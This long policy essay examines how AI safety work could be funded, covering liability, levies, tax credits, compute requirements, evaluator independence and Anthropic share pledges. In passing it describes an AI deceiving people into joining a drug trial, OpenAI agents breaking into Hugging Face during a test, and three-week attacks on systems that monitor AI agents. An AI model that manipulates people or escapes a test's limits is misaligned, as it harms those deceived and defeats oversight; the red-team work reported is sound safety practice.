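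Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would have been $390 million.

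Developers therefore have to pay any fines and the cost of their own compliance, which in Illinois will presumably include the auditors' fees. None of these duties requires them to fund outside research. Faivre and Cen (2026) write in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that AI laws rely on public monitoring and enforcement but don't fund them. The US Congress allowed at most $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the 2026 financial year.

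### Liability for harm and near misses

People harmed by an AI model can already sue its developer, but in the United States they usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares this to a crash involving an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to everyone else on the road. Similarly, a developer that has run all the standard tests will probably escape liability when a criminal gets around its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

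Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to the most capable AI, as they do to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. If a tiger injures a neighbour, its owner pays, however good the cage was. Under the same rule, a developer would have to ask whether the standard tests were good enough, because it would pay for any harm they missed.

This can seem unfair to a developer that took every precaution anyone knew of. Opponents also point out that experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas everybody agrees that dynamite is dangerous. They would rather have courts and legislatures define developers' duties, as courts have done for products as technical as chainsaws. The law could help victims by making an accused developer prove it had met those duties.

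That would remove much of the difficulty of proving negligence. But sometimes a developer will do everything the law requires and its model will still hurt someone. Like Feinberg's hiker, the developer should then pay for the damage even if it did nothing wrong. The court only has to measure harm that has already happened, so disagreement about catastrophes is not a good reason to spare the developer.

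Neither kind of liability works well when the harm is more than the company is worth. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $15 trillion of harm, and its developer is worth $1.5 trillion. The developer's expected loss is at most a thousandth of its value, or $1.5 billion. It would not spend $5 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $15 billion of expected harm. Harm on this scale is possible without extinction. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

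Weil proposes making developers pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The court would award them ordinary damages, plus punitive damages for the much larger catastrophe that a system that deceives people might have caused.

If there were 1,000 near misses for every $15 trillion catastrophe, courts could charge the developer $15 billion for each near miss, which it could pay. If there were only 10, they would have to charge $1.5 trillion each time, which is everything the developer has. If there were fewer than 10, developers would again expect to pay for only part of the risk. Weil accepts that his approach fails for the most extreme risks if near misses are rare, and says that governments might then have to approve models before release,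 as they do with drugs.

The courts would also have to estimate the size of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Since estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, the damages could too. A developer facing billions in damages would have a strong reason to hide its near misses, so the approach depends on mandatory incident reports like California's.

Anthropic supported a narrower form of liability in a letter about SB 1047, an earlier California bill. It accepted that a developer should share liability if its failure to follow best practice had contributed to an actual catastrophe. Weil objects that best practice may be inadequate when nobody has solved the underlying safety problems.

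Even Weil doesn't expect liability to pay for enough public research, because a developer can't easily charge everyone who benefits from it. He suggests prizes and government subsidies, with philanthropy filling the remaining gaps.

### Making the whole industry liable

If the responsible developer can't pay in full, Friedman would make other developers pay the rest. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance. When an insurer fails, other insurers help cover the claims against it.

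Suppose the developer in the earlier example has five rivals worth $1 trillion each. After a $15 trillion catastrophe, the developer would pay $1.5 trillion and its rivals would owe the other $13.5 trillion, of which they could pay only $5 trillion. The victims would receive $6.5 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion. Before the catastrophe, the industry's expected loss would be $6.5 billion, much closer to the expected harm of $15 billion.

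Each developer would then have a reason to watch its rivals and help make their models safer. A developer that pays for a new monitoring method today gains little when rivals copy it, but under Friedman's scheme it would gain more, because safer rivals would be less likely to leave it with a bill. The scheme could therefore lead developers to fund some of the public research that donors pay for now.

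An obvious objection is moral hazard, since a developer may take less care if its rivals will share the cost of any harm it causes. Friedman's simplest answer is that the responsible developer should spend everything it has before anyone else pays. That could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough, so Friedman also considers treating the rivals' payments as loans. In any case, developers already expect someone else, currently the public, to bear the cost of harm they can't pay for.

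A more serious weakness is how Friedman would divide the bill. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure how big a developer is, so a large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one. A catastrophe might also make investors sell shares in every AI company, leaving the rivals with much less than $5 trillion when they had to pay. And as Friedman acknowledges, the scheme achieves little if courts rarely find a developer liable.

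### Taxes and levies

A government can collect a tax before anything goes wrong and without proving who caused a particular harm. Faivre and Cen suggest a tax on unusually high profits for the catastrophic risks of large models. The tax would not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. It probably would have raised nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025, because both spent far more than they earned.

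Governments could tax computing, which even loss-making developers buy. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train and run most AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research, but he leaves the question open. A 2% levy on Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs would have raised $179 million in the first half of 2026, roughly twice the UK AI Security Institute's budget for the year.

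A tax on the computing used to train AI models might not keep up with the danger they pose. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that such a tax raises less as training becomes more efficient. If a developer learns to train the same model with half the chips, it pays half the tax, although the model is just as dangerous.

Jones's main argument suggests that developers couldn't cover the whole cost. American officials value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. After accounting for how much spending could reduce the risk, Jones finds that it is worth spending at least 1% of national income every year in most of his scenarios, even without counting future generations. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little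 to reduce it. For the United States, 1% is about $290 billion a year, or six times the combined total spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. If Jones is even roughly right, taxpayers would have to pay much of the cost.

A levy could still pay for the kind of work that donors fund now, which costs far less. The government would have to reserve the money for that purpose, because tax revenue can otherwise be spent on anything. Faivre and Cen cite as a precedent American tobacco companies, whose fees help pay for the agency that regulates them. They also warn that AI companies might lobby for exemptions or move their data centres abroad.

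Campaigning for a levy could be a good use of a donor's money. If a $5 million campaign had a 5% chance of winning a levy that raised $300 million a year for safety research, its expected return would be $15 million a year. That could easily beat a $5 million research grant. The 5% is a guess, though, and the companies would probably spend heavily to oppose the levy.

### When developers and regulators disagree about risk

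A tax that also changes developers' decisions is harder to design than one that only raises money. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is more optimistic about its product than the public is. In the model, the regulator can't observe what the developer believes.

For example, suppose a developer expects to earn $5 billion from a model that could cause $100 billion of harm. The public puts the chance of this at 10%, so it expects $10 billion of harm and doesn't want the model released. The developer puts the chance at 1%. If the government will charge it for any harm, the developer expects to pay only $1 billion, so it releases the model. Charging ten times the harm would prevent the release, but the regulator would have to know that the developer's estimate was 1%, and the developer might not tell the truth.

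Courts also award damages after the harm has happened, so optimism among developers weakens liability in the same way. The government could instead tax the expected harm in advance. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such a tax can lead a developer to make the right decision about full release, but may encourage too much experimentation beforehand.

One proposal is for a regulator to either approve a model or order a trial of a fixed size, then use the results to decide whether to allow a full release. The regulator would not have to guess what the developer believes. But the trial has to be safe, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The developer would bear the cost of delay and testing, but would not have to fund public research.

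### Tax credits for safety

Some tax proposals would pay developers to do more safety work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposed a 25% tax credit for spending on AI security research and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on security research than it did the year before and publish the findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

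Suppose a developer raises its safety spending from $300 million to $400 million. If the credit covers all $400 million, the developer gets $100 million back, so taxpayers pay for the entire increase. If it covers only the extra $100 million, taxpayers pay $25 million. Either way, the public helps pay the developer to reduce a risk it creates, just as the government paid the dye works for each tonne of waste it removed. A developer could also claim the credit for work it had always done by relabelling it as safety research.

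AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that credits may be easier to pass than other measures, because politicians can present them as an investment in American leadership and don't have to restrict any company. Credits might also produce more safety work, which could be enough for someone who cares only about reducing the risk.

In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel (2025) also propose using the tax system to encourage safety work, which they think developers badly underfund. *Racing to Safety*, a related article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, comes closer to the polluter-pays principle. It proposes combining tax credits for safety research with a rule that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spends the money on public safety programmes. The tax authority would need a reliable way to tell which developers were unsafe.

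### An AI superfund

In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) suggests copying a Vermont law that charges fossil fuel companies for climate damage. The law applies to companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over about 20 years. Each must pay a share of what the state spends on repairing the damage and preparing for more.

An AI version could work as follows. Suppose a state spends $200 million recovering from cyberattacks. It first estimates how much of the cost is due to AI, say 30%, or $60 million. It then divides this among developers in proportion to how many people use their models, so a developer with half the users owes $30 million. Finally, it spends the money on repairs and better defences.

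Frazier thinks dividing the costs may be easier than it sounds because a handful of companies make the most widely used models. But AI models can differ greatly in how much they help a hacker, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever company emits it. The attackers might have chosen a little-used model for its poor safeguards. The developer with half the users would then pay for a rival's carelessness and have little reason to improve its own safeguards. Frazier accepts that the scheme depends on a fair and accurate way to assign costs.

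A superfund like Vermont's also collects money only after the damage has begun, so it is badly suited to preventing a catastrophe. The federal Superfund avoided part of this problem by taxing industry. An AI fund that did the same would in effect be a levy.

### Requiring a share for safety

A government could also require developers to spend a fixed share of their budget or computing power on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

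Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. This is the closest available public measure of a leading developer's safety effort, but it covers only one week and relies on rough labels for different kinds of work. If Anthropic's whole research budget is split similarly, the company would have to increase its safety share more than fivefold to reach a third.

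In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning AI far more capable than people. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team responsible and the team's two leaders resigned, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Because the pledge was voluntary, no regulator could make OpenAI keep it.

The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because it didn't grow with the company. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing, promises 20 of them, and doubles its supply every year. After four years it has 1,600 units, and the promised 20 are just over 1% of the total. A legal requirement would therefore have to apply to current computing, and auditors would have to be able to check it.

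Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is much harder to tell safety research from capability research, which makes models more powerful, partly because some work is both. Anthropic plans its computing as a single pool and doesn't assess each use, so an auditor would find few of the necessary records. Six AI and chip companies made an agreement with the White House in September 2026 that provides for independent auditors but doesn't set an amount of computing for safety research.

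### Whose computing should go to safety?

Gan, an economist, asks whether a developer should take extra computing for safety from customers or from capability research. Gan's model covers one developer over 18 months, from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. At first, the developer uses half of its computing for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. Its total computing doubles every six months.

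Gan assumes a 75% chance that people lose control of AI if the developer continues at full speed. Gan takes this figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present it as an estimate. A regulator tries to reduce the risk without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would have received in those 18 months, or delaying any advance by more than a year. In the main version, the danger ends once the developer reaches the final level of capability.

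Taking computing power from customers worsens their service but doesn't delay capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also delays the better models customers are waiting for and keeps people exposed to each dangerous stage for longer.

The extra computing for safety can come from customers or from capability research. The choice depends largely on whether customers can use capability research's computing once that research ends. If they can, they lose a lot when the research is delayed, so they are better off giving up some computing now. If they can't, they lose much less from a delay. In the main version, the extra computing should come from customers if they could eventually use more than 63.5% of the developer's computing. Otherwise, some should come from capability research.

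| Policy | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Take from customers, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Take from research, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Take from customers, mostly early | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

The row that takes computing from research assumes customers can never use more than 45%. In these results, when the computing is taken matters more than where it comes from, because safety knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, taking computing from customers early reduces it to 14%.

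It is less certain who should give up computing, because the answer changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of it. Above that share, less is lost by slowing capability research. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went on uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those accounts that Anthropic should slow capability research to make room for safety. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

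Other assumptions matter just as much. If each further cut in service hurts customers much more than the last, capability research should give up computing power regardless of what customers could use later. The model also doesn't include rivals' responses, and uses the one-year limit on delays as a stand-in.

The model is also of limited use for the polluter-pays argument because it measures lost services and contains no prices, so it can't show whether customers, shareholders or staff would end up paying for the safety work. A critic might prefer to take the computing from capability research anyway, since that research creates the danger.

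All the policies in the table leave the catastrophe more likely than not, so a regulator who believed the 75% figure should demand a much larger sacrifice. If customers could lose up to 34.5% of their services and the developer also slowed capability research slightly, it could reduce the risk to about 34%. But a developer that met even a very high requirement could choose which safety questions its researchers studied and which results they published.

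## Can safety research paid for by developers be trusted?

The critic wants AI developers to pay for research into whether their models are dangerous. But a developer that pays for this research has a conflict of interest, meaning a stake in the result that could bias someone's judgment, even if it doesn't. A restaurant should pay for its own hygiene inspection, but few diners would trust an inspector the owner had hired and could sack.

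METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, tries to avoid this problem by not charging the companies it evaluates. Donors therefore pay for inspections of companies as rich as Anthropic. If the critic persuaded those donors to stop, the public might have to rely on inspectors the companies had hired.

### How money can bias honest research

A company can influence research by funding only the studies it expects to have favorable results, without asking anyone to lie. For example, a developer might pay for tests of whether its chatbot refuses to explain bomb-making, but never for tests of whether lonely users come to depend on it.

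Something similar seems to happen with medicines. In 2006 the psychiatrist Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another. When a manufacturer sponsored the trial, its drug came out ahead 90% of the time, so two drugs could each beat the other, depending on who paid for the trial. A company can get this result honestly, for instance by testing its drug against a poorly chosen dose of the rival's.

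A developer can also influence which results people see. Suppose ten teams measure how often a model ignores a safety instruction and find rates of 5%, 7%, 8%, 9%, 10%, 10%, 11%, 12%, 13% and 15%, an average of 10%. If the developer blocks publication of the five highest results, the published average is 7.8%, even though every team did its work properly.

Evaluators may also hope to be hired again. If five developers each pay an evaluator $2 million a year, offending one of them puts a fifth of its income at risk, and its staff may soften the occasional sentence without noticing. Access can have the same effect even if the company pays nothing, because a researcher who will need its unreleased models next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

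The best evidence on how much sponsorship matters comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the health research network Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of the other studies had found that a treatment worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would have. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often.

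These studies did about as well as the others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding (hiding who gets which treatment). A reader who checked only the quality of the methods would therefore have missed the difference.

Companies may mostly run trials of drugs that already look promising, which could explain some of the gap without bias. Researchers without industry money can be biased too. The effect could easily differ in size in AI, where research lacks some of medicine's protections. Many drug trials have to be registered before they start, so outsiders can notice when a result never appears, whereas an AI developer can run many safety tests without anyone outside the company knowing.

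### What AI companies study

For AI, most of the evidence is about which questions researchers choose to study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers about safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

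The companies increasingly focused on alignment and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or the false statements and copyright violations that could get a company sued. Academics had come to do almost all the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have little commercial reason to publicise problems with products they already sell.

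But the universities' figure was only 6%, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Academics may avoid these subjects because they can't get the data. Companies hold the records of how people use their models and what goes wrong, and they often insist on approving what their academic partners publish. Withholding this data can let a company influence even independent research it doesn't fund.

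A donor who worries mainly about catastrophe may find the pattern mildly reassuring, since companies publish a good deal on alignment, the subject she cares about. But a count of papers can't show whether their findings are sound. Any bias in the companies' research would also spread widely, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities did.

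### Who pays, who chooses and who can block a report

When outsiders study a developer's models, different parties can pay for the work, choose the questions and control publication. METR's work at Anthropic is an example. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and the use of its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive details.

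METR took no payment for an assessment it finished at Anthropic in late October, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR can afford to work this way because it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August (METR, *Updates*).

Staff from the consulting firm Accenture will work inside Anthropic, where they will attack its newest models to find weaknesses, assess the models' alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or a government (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's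 programming tool.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably passes the financial test, since it has revenue of about $70 billion a year, but its evaluation unit could still come to depend on Anthropic's money. Accenture also sells its clients help with using AI, so a damning report on Claude could hurt its own business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators, such as Accenture's, may see or how they should report it.

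In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. One investor in Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, is OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. This gives Goodfire a possible conflict of interest, since Anthropic could gain from bad news about OpenAI.

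Developers also fund outside researchers. Several joined with philanthropists to create the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers, manages the fund, so the industry has a say in what the research it pays for will study. OpenAI has also run its own programmes, such as $10 million in grants for alignment research that it announced with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt in 2023.

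| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic | METR's donors, with free use of models from Anthropic | METR, within the access it gets | Can remove some details but can't veto |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and Accenture | No general standard yet |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Varies; METR relies on donors | Agreed with OpenAI | Can remove details and ask for delays |
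| AI Safety Fund | Developers and some philanthropists | The developers' industry body | Depends on the grant terms |
| A developer's own grants | The developer, sometimes with donors | The developer picks among proposals | Depends on the grant terms |

A developer's grant to a university can leave a researcher freer than this table suggests. Once the developer has paid for a three-year project on public models, it can't easily stop a critical paper unless the contract allows it to. The researcher may still want a second grant, though, which could discourage criticism.

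### What METR has been willing to publish

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the company on that evidence alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

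In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a harsher review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined whether Anthropic's models might cause a disaster by pursuing aims the company didn't intend. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough yet. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

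Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the deep access that the company gave METR's embedded staff. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it removed nothing from it, and its comments didn't change any of the conclusions. This is good evidence that METR will criticise a company that has power over its work, but weaker evidence that companies will usually allow such criticism, because the public may never hear about vetoed reviews.

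A better test of whether deep access discourages disagreement came two weeks later, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's staff had seen extensive private data by then. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but disagreed with the company on an important point, because they thought those models might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

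But readers can check very little of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), a companion to that review, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR's right to disclose the removal is valuable because readers at least know that evidence is missing.

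Earlier cuts had been milder. When OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, METR removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some details of the assurances OpenAI had given it. Sato, speaking for METR in an online discussion of the report, said the cuts had not changed its conclusions or tone.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the evidence missing from the November assessment, but the company refused to provide it. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's reply to the committee, accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The secrecy may be justified if publication would help rivals build dangerous models faster. But Anthropic also gains commercially from it, and neither the public nor Parliament can tell how much of the missing evidence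 was dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

METR's critics think it isn't independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a building where some of those employees also have desks. Accountants face stricter rules, and one who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also objects to the comparison Anthropic's chief executive draws with supervisors who work inside banks, because Anthropic can withdraw the access it has given, whereas a bank that threw out its supervisors would be breaking the law.

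METR's reliance on Anthropic for access seems a stronger objection than its social ties to the company. METR has criticised Anthropic repeatedly despite those ties, and most experts in such a small field know someone at the companies. But if Anthropic withdrew access after a damaging report, METR would have no legal right to regain it, even with independent funding.

Independent funding cannot make up for weak science either. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about auditing AI companies as though they made standard claims that someone could check. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An accountant can compare a company's reported cash with its bank balance, but an AI evaluator often has to make a judgment that other experts might not share. Readers therefore need to see the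 evidence, and they have more reason to care who paid the evaluator.

### What developers can offer

Some safety research is impossible without a developer's help. A developer's staff can study a model months before the public sees it, read its full reasoning and change how it is trained. An outside researcher, even with a large grant, can't do any of this with OpenAI's newest model unless OpenAI agrees.

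Outsiders have found problems quickly when developers gave them access. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had discovered several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which included someone from Redwood Research, also found new weaknesses. The companies' own engineers could fix the weaknesses immediately.

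Computing power is another advantage of developer funding. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had free use of OpenAI's models and needed less than a week on site. A university department could hardly have worked so fast, and a donor might have needed longer than that to approve the grant.

Medicine also gives some reason for optimism about company-funded research. Drug companies pay for many of the trials that doctors rely on, and patients benefit from the results. But a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to submit its trial data to the Food and Drug Administration, whose scientists examine them. Developers could likewise pay for more AI safety research if somebody they don't employ could inspect the data.

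How much independence a project needs also depends on what outsiders can check. Suppose OpenAI pays for a method of detecting lies and publishes the code. Anyone can try it on a model with downloadable weights, so outsiders would soon catch a biased claim. Bias is much harder to catch in a judgment that a secret model is safe to release, because only people inside the company can repeat the work.

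### Separating payment from control

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston, has studied air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry it regulates each supply about half of HEI's core budget, but neither picks the studies. A committee of scientists picks them, and a second committee, which has no part in choosing or supervising the studies, publishes its own commentary on the results.

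Two large studies had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, and in the 1990s the EPA used them to support stricter limits. Industry groups demanded the raw data. The Health Effects Institute, which carmakers helped fund, appointed a new team to reanalyse the data. In 2000 that team largely confirmed the original findings, which strengthened the case for tighter rules.

An AI version of HEI would need a government willing to pay half its budget. If developers contributed $100 million a year, a matching US contribution would be ten times the most that Congress allowed the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2026. The institute would also need guaranteed access to models, because nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's permission. HEI doesn't have this problem, since its scientists can measure roadside air without asking carmakers. A law or a long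 contract would have to guarantee both access to models and the right to publish.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence that such separation works. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 factories in a system where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did.

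For about half the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the pool may explain only part of these results.

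AI developers could pay into a pool like this in proportion to the computing power they use. If six developers each had six evaluators working inside the company, at $1 million a year per evaluator, the total would be $36 million a year, less than 0.1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic alone spent in 2025. Staffing the pool would be harder than funding it. Its managers would need enough qualified evaluators to assign them at random, and a second team to repeat some of the tests. So far only a handful of organisations do this work, and some of their staff know the people they would be assessing.

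Payments into the pool would have to be compulsory, or at least fixed for several years. If six developers each gave $6 million voluntarily, one could withdraw its money in response to a critical report. The evaluators might then be less critical of the other five.

Even compulsory fees can leave an industry with some influence. American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and a company can't withhold them if the agency rejects its drug. But Congress has to renew the system every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over terms such as how quickly it should review drugs. AI developers would probably want similar negotiations over access and delays, so it would be safer to set those terms in law before developers start paying.

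The Alignment Project already uses part of the design for research grants. Companies contribute to the fund, but a state institute runs it. The main weakness is that the companies give voluntarily, so the institute can't count on their money for the next round.

Evaluators should also be paid in cash rather than shares. An evaluator with a fixed fee of $1 million keeps the full amount whatever it finds. If the fee were $1 million in the developer's shares, and a damning report cut the share price by 20%, the evaluator would lose $200,000. A cash rule is easy to write into a contract, but the contract would also have to bar the evaluator's staff and their families from owning the developer's shares. A charity that keeps donated shares in an AI company can face a similar problem.

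Until a pool exists, donors have a better reason to pay for independent evaluation than for most research into new safety methods, because developers can fund that research and outsiders can often test the methods. Independent evaluation needn't cost donors much. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people about eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. At $1 million per person per year, that is about $500,000. Anthropic could easily reimburse that amount, but direct payment would make METR harder to trust.

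## Do gifts of money and shares from AI companies count as developers paying?

A safety group that refuses a developer's fees may still come to depend on gifts of the developer's shares. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders, its staff and the company have promised to give some of that wealth away. If such gifts count as developers paying, the complaint that developers pay too little for safety may soon be much weaker.

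### Where the money is

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the November sale price, the Associated Press reported. In its stock market filing, the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026). The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much or to whom, and they may have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares. But they already have cash from November, when each sold about $280 million of shares. The total, nearly $2 billion, is slightly more than Manifund expects all donors to give to AI safety in 2026.

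The value of the pledge changes with the share price. The founders held about $99 billion of stock at the last private price, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). That price raised the value of the pledge by about $33 billion within a month, although no founder had promised a larger percentage. The pledge could lose the same amount just as quickly.

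About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares too. The company matches pledges from longer-serving staff three to one and pledges from newer staff one to one. Faisal cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff have pledged $23 billion and will draw $53 billion in matching gifts, at $95 a share. At the sale price of $83, those amounts would be about $20 billion and $46 billion. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, some gifts may go into donor-advised funds, which let people take the tax benefit at once and choose the charities later.

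The matching programme cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which quotes the stock market filing. That is a little more than the listed donors gave to AI safety that year, but the $541 million covers gifts to any cause.

In October 2026 the company also set up the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and put 846,840,960 shares into it, about 5% of the total. At $83 each they were worth $70 billion. If the share price rises 50% above the sale price, to $124.50, Anthropic's board may add up to 2% more of the company's shares, and it may do so again after each further 50% rise. The price has to close above the threshold on at least 90 of 120 trading days. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns, and for now Anthropic's board decides what the fund does with the shares.

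At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint its board. Axios's Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, put the stake at about $130 billion, while the blog The Counterfactual put it at $180 billion. In October 2025 the foundation said it would commit $25 billion, initially to health and to AI resilience, which means helping society withstand AI's risks. It now lists AI resilience as one of three priorities, alongside life sciences and support for civil society. Manifund guesses that the foundation's AI resilience grants will total $250 million in 2026, which is 1% of the $25 billion.

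Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune Coefficient Giving distributes, were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. They haven't named the nonprofit.

| Source | Rough value | Status in late 2026 | Amount for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112bn | Pledged, but revocable | Unknown |
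| Anthropic's staff | $20bn | Pledged, mostly locked until spring 2027 | Unknown |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $46bn | Mostly still to come; cost $541m in 2025 | Unknown |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | Transferred to a company Anthropic owns | Unknown |
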